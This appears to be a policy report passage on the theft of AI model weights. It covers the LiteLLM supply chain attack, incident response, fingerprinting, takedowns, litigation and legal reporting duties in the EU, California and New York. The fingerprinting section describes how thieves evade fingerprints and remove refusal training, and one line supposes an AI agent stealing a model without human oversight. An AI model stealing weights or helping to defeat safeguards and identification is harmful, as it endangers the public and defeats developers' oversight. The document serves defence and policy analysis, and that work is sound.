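A release normally also needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. But removing it would have left more noticeable entries in the logs.

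The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times for 21 October.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker turns off protections and changes the release system |
| 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 is on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious container images appear |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release jobs |
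| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

An alert about the disabled protections could have warned LiteLLM more than an hour before the release. The company also lost almost an hour between the researcher's report and its own discovery. It was early morning on the US west coast, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could access its container registry. A company that publishes software at all hours needs someone on duty at all hours who can withdraw a release.

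Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of affected organisations is probably much smaller. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

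LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the version on a computer with internet access to assume their credentials were stolen and to change every credential the computer could reach. The company took the same precaution and began revoking all its own tokens, including those for outside vendors, even though Jensen and Wang believed they had identified every token the attacker could have obtained.

### What LiteLLM has changed

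Dholakia and Jaff report that after the March attack, LiteLLM deleted or replaced the affected keys and others close to them, and removed about 6,000 old branches, or separate lines of work, from its code repository. Dholakia and Jaffer write that it also paused releases until it had built a new pipeline with isolated environments.

These measures addressed the March attack, in which a compromised scanner read a publishing key. They did little to stop someone with the owner's token, who could create new branches and use the new pipeline. LiteLLM would have prevented the October attack by revoking the master key in May, which is much simpler than rebuilding a pipeline.

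On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key it used to sign its container images. LiteLLM reports that it has signed releases without a stored key since 15 November, so there is no longer a key to steal. But signing this way would not have stopped the October release, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it.

LiteLLM has also opened a private registry for urgent security fixes. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into a working attack. For the most severe flaws, organisations with access to the registry now get time to update before LiteLLM publishes the fix and the advisory.

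This would have helped with the database flaw of April 2026, which someone tried to exploit soon after it became public. But everyone else has to wait longer for the fix. If an attacker gets the fix from the private registry or finds the flaw independently, those users cannot yet update to protect themselves. The arrangement therefore depends on the wait being short and on LiteLLM keeping the registry secure.

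The security company Trail of Bits has also examined LiteLLM's code and proposed fixes, through a programme it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM says it will release fixes from this work over three to four weeks, with fixes for the most severe flaws going to the private registry first. They may remove flaws that another attacker could use, but a code review would not have revoked the forgotten key. To prevent that kind of oversight, a company needs a list of exposed credentials, with each entry kept open until someone has tried the old key and confirmed that it no longer works.

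### What missing logs leave open

After a breach, companies often say they found "no evidence" of a theft. The value of that statement depends on whether their logs would have recorded one. If the storage system logs every file it sends out, and the logs are complete, finding nothing is good evidence that the files are safe. If nobody turned on that logging, the logs would look the same whether or not an intruder had copied the model.

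Probability makes the difference clear. Let p be the chance of a theft before anyone looks at the logs, and d the chance that the logs would reveal a theft if one had happened. If investigators find nothing, and innocent activity never looks like theft, the remaining chance is:

P(theft | nothing found) = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

As an illustration, suppose an intruder got close to the weights and the team estimates a 30% chance that they were stolen. If the logs would reveal 95% of thefts, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would reveal only 20%, it falls only to about 26%. A search that finds nothing is therefore much stronger evidence against theft at a company whose logs would reveal most thefts.

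Logs can be incomplete for several reasons, including deletion by an attacker. At LiteLLM, the attacker deleted the records of the jobs that stole the engineers' tokens, and later deleted the records of the malicious release. Investigators still reconstructed the attack, which suggests they had other evidence. A company without such evidence might have missed both the token theft and the release.

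Many companies also delete old logs to save money. LiteLLM dates the first use of its master key to 10 October. To rule out earlier use, it would need access records from 27 May onward. A company that keeps logs for 90 days would have lost about the first eight weeks of those records by 21 October, when the investigation began. Even complete logs may not show what an intruder took. A record that an account opened a repository does not always show which files the account copied, and a thief who hides weights in ordinary-looking answers may leave nothing unusual in the traffic figures.

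Early findings are less reliable than later ones. LiteLLM published updates during its investigation and later said that some of the assumptions in them were wrong or incomplete. It left the original text in place with a notice pointing to the final account, so readers can see what changed.

A developer can make a negative finding more convincing by saying which systems it checked, what period the logs covered and where records were missing. It should base its precautions on what the intruder could have reached. If a compromised account could open the checkpoint storage and the read logs are missing, the developer should plan as if the intruder has copied the weights.

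## What can be done after a model is stolen

A developer can disable a stolen credential because a server it controls checks the credential each time someone uses it, but no server checks a copied weights file. The thief loads the file on their own machines, where it works as well as the original, and can easily copy it again. Replacing keys and rebuilding servers protects the developer's next model but doesn't affect the stolen copy.

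A developer can still prevent a thief from using a stolen model if the thief took only an encrypted file. The developer encrypts its own copy with a new key and destroys the old key, so the thief cannot obtain it later. This does not work if the thief already has the old key or read the decrypted weights on a running server.

A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a rival could match the model after two years with about an eighth of the computing power used to train it. But a model that can help someone make a weapon on the day of the theft can still do so years later.

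### Why deployment corrections do not reach the copy

Developers usually deal with a dangerous model by restricting the service through which people use it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out five ways to do this: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing or filtering some of its functions, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

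In the paper's fictional example, a company raises the number of prompts that users may send per hour, which makes the model much more useful for running AI agents. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and the group's agents slow down because every step requires a request to the company's servers. If the group had its own copy of the weights, the new limit would not affect it.

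O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that a developer offers through an interface it controls, and call the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models with public weights. They therefore recommend that developers keep control of access and take particular care when a partner organisation holds the weights.

Withdrawing a stolen model from the market could make matters worse, because customers who use it to find flaws in their own software would lose it while the thief would still have it. The developer may still need to strengthen the safeguards on its service after a theft. Someone with the weights can test millions of prompts in private to find those that get past the model's refusals, then use them on the public version.

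Corrections work well when an intruder has stolen access to a model but not the model itself, as with the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview. A developer therefore needs to find out early whether anyone copied the weights out of its systems.

### Removal requests

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also share pieces of it with one another, so there was no central host that Meta could ask to delete the weights.

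After LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta sent removal notices. In March 2023 GitHub took down a tool that helped people download the weights, but the files kept circulating. Within weeks of the leak, programmers were running versions of LLaMA on ordinary laptops. In July Meta released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses, so it had little reason to pursue the old copies. The notices did not recover the model, but they probably made it harder for casual users to find and riskier for companies to use openly.

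In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand that the model be removed. Other users then published modified versions. Mistral may have judged that an old model was not worth a dispute, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do if someone leaked its best one.

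Removal requests work fastest when a few large sites hold the copies, but the requests can miss some copies, as happened with Claude Code's source code. A developer therefore also has to search other hosts and keep looking for renamed or converted copies.

The legal basis for takedown requests is uncertain. Hosts in the United States usually act on copyright notices, but courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, which a training program calculates automatically. Hosts may still remove a stolen model under their own rules. Sites that ignore complaints are harder to deal with, and if the thief never publishes the model, the developer has no host to contact.

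### Trade-secret suits and injunctions

Trade-secret law is a better fit for model weights than copyright because it protects information regardless of who or what produced it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must show that the information is valuable because others do not know it, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can also sue a company that received the secret from someone else, if the company knew or had reason to know that the secret was stolen.

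A court can award damages or issue an injunction, such as an order for a competitor to stop using a stolen model, delete its copies and hand over its records. These orders are most useful against an identifiable company with offices, customers and bank accounts in a country where the court has power.

Most of the AI cases so far concern employees rather than supply chain intruders. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI for competitors. The court could act within days because xAI knew whom to sue. A developer whose weights were stolen through a poisoned package may know only the address of a rented server, and not who was using it.

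Once anyone can download a stolen model, the information is no longer secret, and the owner may have no claim against people who find it later. The original thief remains liable but may be unable to pay damages. The developer therefore has to act before the model spreads, even though that is when it knows least about who has it.

A suit can also expose the developer's own mistakes. The defendant can ask what "reasonable measures" the developer took and demand documents about its security. The law does not require perfect protection, but a developer that left a master key in a public repository would have difficulty showing that its measures were reasonable.

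### Prosecutions and the TeamPCP charges

Prosecutors can obtain search warrants and seize computers, which a private company cannot do. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 he had begun copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The conviction came more than three years later and concerned technical documents, not model weights.

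On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged membership in TeamPCP, the group blamed for that year's supply chain attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack. They face 14 charges between them (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Police allege that both were "principal participants" and were paid in cryptocurrency.

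| | Man aged 21 | Man aged 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of charges | 8 | 6 |
| Charges against both men | Possessing data for a computer offence, supplying such data, four counts of unauthorised modification of data | The same |
| Further charges | Dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, refusing to help police access data | None |
| Maximum sentences added together | 56 years | 26 years |

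Courts often let sentences for several offences run at the same time, so the men would probably serve much less than these totals even if convicted on every charge. According to *TeamPCP Arrests* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, the charge of refusing to help police carries up to ten years, more than any of the computer offences. None of the charges specifically concerns the theft of an AI model.

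The younger man also faces charges in the United States, where federal prosecutors in northern California announced an indictment for conspiracy and for obtaining information from a protected computer, according to the Reuters report *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026). *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate*, published by ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, reports that an FBI official called him the group's alleged leader. US prosecutors allege that he and others demanded ransoms in return for promises not to leak stolen data.

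Both men appeared in court in Perth on 27 August, and on 26 October Martin still described them only as charged. The allegations remain unproven, and the alleged leader may dispute at least one important point. In July, before his arrest, he claimed in an interview with the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that somebody else had taken over. He also said he had earned about $20,000 in total from the group, well below the $100,000 in the proceeds charge. He had obvious reasons to understate both his role and his earnings.

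The investigation began in April, after security companies gave information to the police and the FBI, and the arrests came about four months later. That is fast for an international investigation, but a model can be stolen in hours. During those months, the worm spread through TanStack and the group offered GitHub's repositories for sale.

Arresting two people may not stop the others. KrebsOnSecurity quotes a Google analyst who describes TeamPCP as a loose community of skilled individuals, not a gang with a single operator. In May the group offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply chain attack with its published worm. The security company Dataminr concluded that the group was using the contest to recruit people and buy the access they obtained. Australian police have not ruled out further arrests.

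The stolen data also kept circulating. SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram, a messaging service, offering more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from the campaign. Buyers could get it from the broker even if TeamPCP shut down. Victims can still make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but a stolen model would keep working for its buyers whatever happened to the thief.

Prosecution can also deter some criminals, and the seized devices may show what the thief took and who received it. Police estimate that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They expect to find more victims in the seized data and plan to notify them. A developer with incomplete logs might learn from such a search that its model had been copied.

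### Identifying a stolen copy

To sue a company or ask a host to remove a model, the developer has to show that the model is its own. Comparing digests works only for an exact copy. Researchers have therefore developed fingerprints, features that identify a model even after someone has modified it. A fingerprint may arise naturally in training, or the developer may add it deliberately, in which case people often call it a watermark.

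*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, describes a way to test whether a model is a stolen copy without access to its files. The developer writes a set of secret questions. For each one, it checks how its model ranks possible first words of the answer and picks a word just below the most likely group. The word is plausible enough that training the model to produce it barely affects the model, but unusual enough that another model would seldom produce it. The developer then briefly trains its model to give these answers. Later, it puts the same questions to a suspect model and counts the matches.

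The researchers added 24,576 such fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without noticeably reducing its general ability. The fingerprints persisted after further training on standard sets of example conversations. A thief might use this kind of training to adapt a model, but it is much lighter than training on billions of new tokens. The fingerprints also may not persist in a model a hundred times larger.

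The developer can still have strong evidence if a thief erases half the fingerprints. Suppose an unrelated model would give the secret answer to any one question 5% of the time. If the developer asks 20 questions, the chance of at least ten accidental matches is about one in 88 million, assuming the questions are independent. It also helps to have many fingerprints, because every question the developer reveals in court or to a host becomes public, and the thief can then train the model to answer it differently.

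Thieves can also hide a fingerprint without removing it. They can rewrite the model's answers before returning them, or block questions that look like tests. If they have two copies with different fingerprints, they can compare the copies' answers and suppress those that disagree. If they use the model only in private, they never have to let anyone test it.

Natural fingerprints require no preparation, but the evidence they provide can be disputed. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI compared how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer in different models. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and argued that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it. Qwen's weights were public, so nobody needed to steal them, but the case shows how hard it is to prove from a statistical similarity that one model descends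 from another. A developer making that claim would have to show how often unrelated models score as high.

A fingerprint can also identify the source of a leak if each recipient gets a differently marked copy. Mensch said the leaked miqu model carried a watermark. The watermark that Brown and colleagues tested could help trace a copy taken from the developer's own servers.

### What cloud providers can do

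A thief without enough hardware has to rent computing power. O'Brien and colleagues treat computing power as another way to oversee deployed models, since a cloud provider can close an account even when the developer no longer controls the model. Investigators may also need records of who paid for the account and what it connected to, and the provider can preserve these before the thief deletes them.

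Finding the cloud account that runs a stolen model is hard because serving a few people takes little hardware. The weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits each would fit in two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, and many ordinary businesses rent that much. Providers also generally do not inspect their customers' files, and a customer can encrypt them.

The developer could give cloud providers the digest of the stolen file so that they can search for exact copies, but a careful thief would change the file before uploading it. Providers could also look for less specific signs, such as a new account that rents large GPUs and uploads a terabyte, but they would flag many legitimate customers too. A search works best when investigators already have a payment record or network address to narrow it.

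A thief may also use somebody else's account. Martin describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense. They could run a stolen model in the same way, and the activity would appear to come from a customer the provider had trusted for years. Thieves who have their own hardware, as most states do, don't need a cloud provider.

### Assessing the model again and warning others

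Before a theft, a developer can argue that a model is safe partly because its safeguards are hard to bypass. Anthropic's listed protections include filters that block dangerous requests, rules on which customers may use the model without those filters, and rewards for people who report ways around them. These all operate on Anthropic's service, so they don't protect a stolen copy. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, but a thief can remove much of it with further training, as the makers of "uncensored" open models do.

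After a theft, the developer therefore has to reassess the model without counting these safeguards. It can train its own copy of the model to stop refusing, give that copy the tools a thief would have, and test how much it helps with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer then has to consider who probably has the model and what they could do with it. A criminal group with two servers poses a different risk from a state with thousands of specialists and a large computing cluster.

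The results should be compared with models that anyone can already download. If one of those is as capable as the stolen model, the theft may cost the developer a lot of money but add little danger. If the stolen model is far more capable, the risk could last until defences catch up.

The assessment also has to be repeated, because a model that was not dangerous when it was stolen may become so later. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people find ways to improve a model after its release, such as connecting it to tools or writing better prompts. A thief can make the same improvements and can also train the weights directly.

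Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to help with known chemical or biological weapons make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. After a theft, developers can no longer base that argument on good security, so they have to base it on what the model can do and who has the weights.

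The developer can use the assessment to decide whom to warn. In a fictional example by O'Brien and colleagues, the company informs CISA and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to search widely used programs and send the results to their maintainers, who may then be able to fix some flaws before the thief finds them. If the model could help make biological weapons, it would be more useful to warn the government and companies that sell made-to-order DNA.

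The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) is one such warning. It describes the group's methods, lists technical signs of its presence and asks victims to get in touch. The agency published it on 2 July, more than three months after the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, but it was still useful to companies that had not replaced their keys. After a model theft, the developer would have to warn likely targets much sooner, probably before it knew who the thief was.

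A public warning also tells other criminals that the model is available and that someone may be selling it. The developer can reduce this risk by first warning the government and the most exposed targets privately. But a private warning will probably leak if many organisations receive it, and people who are not told cannot prepare.

### What developers have committed to

Published safety policies contain much more on preventing theft than on what happens afterward. A commentary from Tech Policy Press (December 2024) criticized the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for lacking clear, detailed plans for incidents after a model's release. The companies have since revised their policies. The table lists the published commitments most relevant to a stolen model. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it uses the policy versions that METR compared in December 2025.

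| Developer and policy | Relevant commitment | Effect on a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats | Could help to reconstruct the theft |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Security controls for highly capable models, with further safeguards during development for the most dangerous | Protects the original only |
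| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety | Could help others prepare |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | None on a copy already taken |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Steps such as notifying police, closing accounts and shutting down a system if serious harm is imminent | Police could investigate, but the other steps affect only xAI's service |

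None of the commitments in the table specifies who would contact hosts and cloud providers, how soon the company would test the model without its safeguards, or when it would warn likely targets. These gaps do not show that the companies are unprepared. Anthropic says it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents. In announcing its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its approach includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

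Anthropic has done some planning for incidents but has not published the procedures. The policy it used in 2025 committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", including a security incident involving model weights. Its 2024 security plans, which it described as non-binding, included decoys, such as fake model weights, and written procedures for investigating alerts. An intruder who opened the fake weights would set off an alarm, and one who copied them might waste days on a worthless file.

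### Publishing the plan or keeping it secret

Much of the response depends on outsiders, so a developer has good reason to publish its plan. A host that knows what evidence the developer will send can decide in advance how to check it. A cloud provider can arrange for someone to answer urgent requests at night. If several developers publish their plans, they can agree on a common procedure, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for deployment corrections.

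Publishing its response plan would also make it harder for a company to stay silent after a theft. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may avoid corrections for fear of harming their reputation, finances or legal position, and admitting a theft carries the same risks. If a company has promised to warn governments within a certain time, its staff can point to that promise when managers hesitate. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls for developers to report security incidents and their past record as well as their plans, and says OpenAI has previously declined to share such incidents.

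Some measures work only if they are kept secret from the thief. Fake weights are useless once an intruder can recognise them, and a thief who knows the fingerprint questions can train the model to evade them. Publishing the exact signs that trigger an investigation would show an intruder how to avoid one, and publishing the most a company would pay to recover its files would tell extortionists how much to demand. Anthropic gave a similar reason for describing its 2024 security plans only in outline.

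The arguments for publishing a response plan and for keeping it secret mostly apply to different parts of the plan. Knowing that a developer will alert the government within a day, reassess the model within a week and publish an account of the theft later helps hosts, governments and potential victims a lot but gives a thief little. The developer can publish those promises while keeping secret the locations of its decoys, its fingerprint questions and its alarm settings. Anthropic's outline, for example, disclosed that the company planned to use fake weights but not where it would put them.

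## Legal duties to report a model breach

The law may require a developer to report a theft of model weights, regardless of the developer's own policies. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the copying of an advanced model's weights is reportable even if it causes no harm. California and New York require a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Older laws on personal data, securities and network security can also apply, although lawmakers did not write them for model weights.

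### Five days under the EU Code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice published by the Commission does.

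| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the chain of events, the model, the harm and the company's response, as far as the company knows them, along with anything it thinks the authorities should do. The company can leave gaps if it identifies them. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company can resolve a theft without recovering the copy, because the Code calls for repairing the harm only "if possible".

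A signatory could not easily argue that theft by a human outsider falls outside the rule, because the Code's glossary defines exfiltration to include the transfer of weights "or associated assets" by an unauthorised actor. The rule's wording still fits such a theft awkwardly. The deadline applies when the "involvement" of a company's model led to the breach, and the final report must describe the model outputs that contributed to it, but no outputs contribute when somebody copies a file from a disk.

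A company that has not signed the Code might have more room to argue that it need not report a theft. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Theft is not listed, though the loss of a very valuable model might count as serious harm to property.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules. Meta declined to sign. Article 55 still applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to show the AI Office another adequate way of complying.

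The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's injury condition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text of the law in the AGORA legislation database, *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

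If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a second deadline gives the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. This does not close the gap, because a theft is not a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone. If thieves copied a model that could help them make a nerve agent, the developer would, on a literal reading, have no duty to report the theft while the thieves were still preparing the attack.

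Legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm as a concession to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

If an AI agent acting alone stole a model worth more than $1 billion, California law might require the developer of the agent or of the stolen model to report the theft, even if no one was injured. A critical safety incident also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which covers losses of more than $1 billion when a frontier model commits theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law counts intangible property toward those losses. A lawyer could object that copying a file does not deprive the owner of it, and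 the law does not count a fall in a company's share value as a loss of property.

### New York's change of trigger

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a broader trigger. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the first version covered the theft or accidental release of weights, and unauthorised access to them, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been harmed yet. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes by an autonomous model. This would probably have covered the theft of a model that could help make a biological weapon, but not the theft of a weak one.

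Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten version uses California's definition, including the condition that death or bodily injury result.

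New York's legislators kept a shorter deadline than California's. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they held out for 72 hours. The reporting period also starts earlier than in California. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a developer to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer must report stolen weights only if it has reason to believe both that someone took them and that someone was harmed as a result.

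The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's comparison, puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. A company that feared losing customers or investors might decide that keeping a breach quiet was worth the risk of such a fine.

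Both states also require these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to report any theft of weights to the government within a day, New York can penalise it for breaking that promise, even though the Act itself does not require a report. Precise promises are therefore more valuable to the public but riskier for the company. Developers also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that does not disclose a theft must still be careful what it says about the model's safety.

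The new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. It might require companies to report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, though a company could challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act.

### Federal bills that would count the theft alone

Congress could replace both state laws with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration, and does not require that injury result. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

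The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules. The bill would require more on stolen weights than California or New York does, although people who favour strict AI laws often oppose such pre-emption because a federal law may be weaker than the state laws it overrides.

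Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. It covers theft, unauthorised access, attempts that had a "credible prospect" of success, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a month-long violation could bring penalties of about $60 million.

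Neither bill had become law by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that no AI bill approved by a committee had reached the House floor. Three days earlier, Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Developers therefore have to prepare for New York's January deadline, even though Congress may later change the rules.

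### Laws on personal data, investors and networks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides how to use personal data must report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Every US state has its own breach law. California's gives companies 30 days to notify residents, but allows them to take longer if a police investigation requires it or they need time to work out the extent of the breach.

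These laws can apply even if no customer database was stolen. Malicious packages usually collect passwords, and California treats a username together with a working password for an online account as personal information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, also concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, since people may be able to extract some of that data from it. Even if only the weights were stolen, the developer may therefore have to test whether the model can reproduce names and addresses.

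Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. US companies must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and they must decide without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

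The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, covers cloud services, data centres and many other essential businesses, but a company is not covered just because it develops AI models. Covered companies must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. For cloud providers and several other digital services, a 2024 EU regulation defines an incident as significant if it can lead to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. A company that both trains models and sells cloud services might therefore have to report stolen training code within a day, long before any deadline in the laws written for AI.

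### A worked example

A hypothetical private AI developer based in California sells its model in New York and the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. On Monday 1 February 2027, its security team confirms that a poisoned package let an intruder copy a checkpoint of its best model. The intruder took no personal data, and nobody has suffered any harm.

| Law | Who would receive the first report | Deadline | Does the developer have to report? |
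|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | AI Office | 5 days: Saturday 6 February | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No, because there is no injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | No, for the same reason |
| GDPR | Data-protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | No, unless the weights reveal personal data |
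| California breach law | Affected residents | 30 days from discovery | No |
| US securities rules | The public | 4 business days from finding the loss material | No, because the company is not listed |
| NIS2 | National authority or response team | 24 hours from awareness | Only if the company runs a covered service |

The developer has to report the theft to EU authorities but may have no duty to tell anyone in its own country. The FBI and CISA would learn of the theft only if the developer chose to inform them or another authority did.

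The Saturday deadline applies if the team knew nothing before Monday. The Code also covers incidents that a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood", so if a strong alarm sounded on the previous Friday, a cautious developer would count the days from that day. The developer probably has to count the weekend too, because the Code uses "business days" elsewhere but only "days" here.

The developer must also review its Model Report, where it justified the model's risks to the AI Office. If that justification relied on keeping the weights secure, the theft has undermined it. The developer must update the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it.

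Now suppose that in June the thief uses the model in an attack that injures several people. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers that the theft led to the injuries, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe it did. Under either law, if more people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority. By the time of the attack, the thief has had the model for four months, and the developer may never learn which model the attacker used.

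### The same theft with different facts

If the intruder copied only training code, the developer would have no duty under the weights clause in California or New York, even if someone was later harmed. The EU Code is less clear because its glossary does not define "associated assets". Training code is a natural candidate, though, and the Code's list of serious breaches is open-ended. If the intruder copied the complete training code, the developer would be safer reporting it. Copying a few old scripts would probably not amount to a serious breach. The AI Incident Reporting Act defines weights to include other internal artifacts that are enough to reproduce or run the model. Code rarely meets that test without the data.

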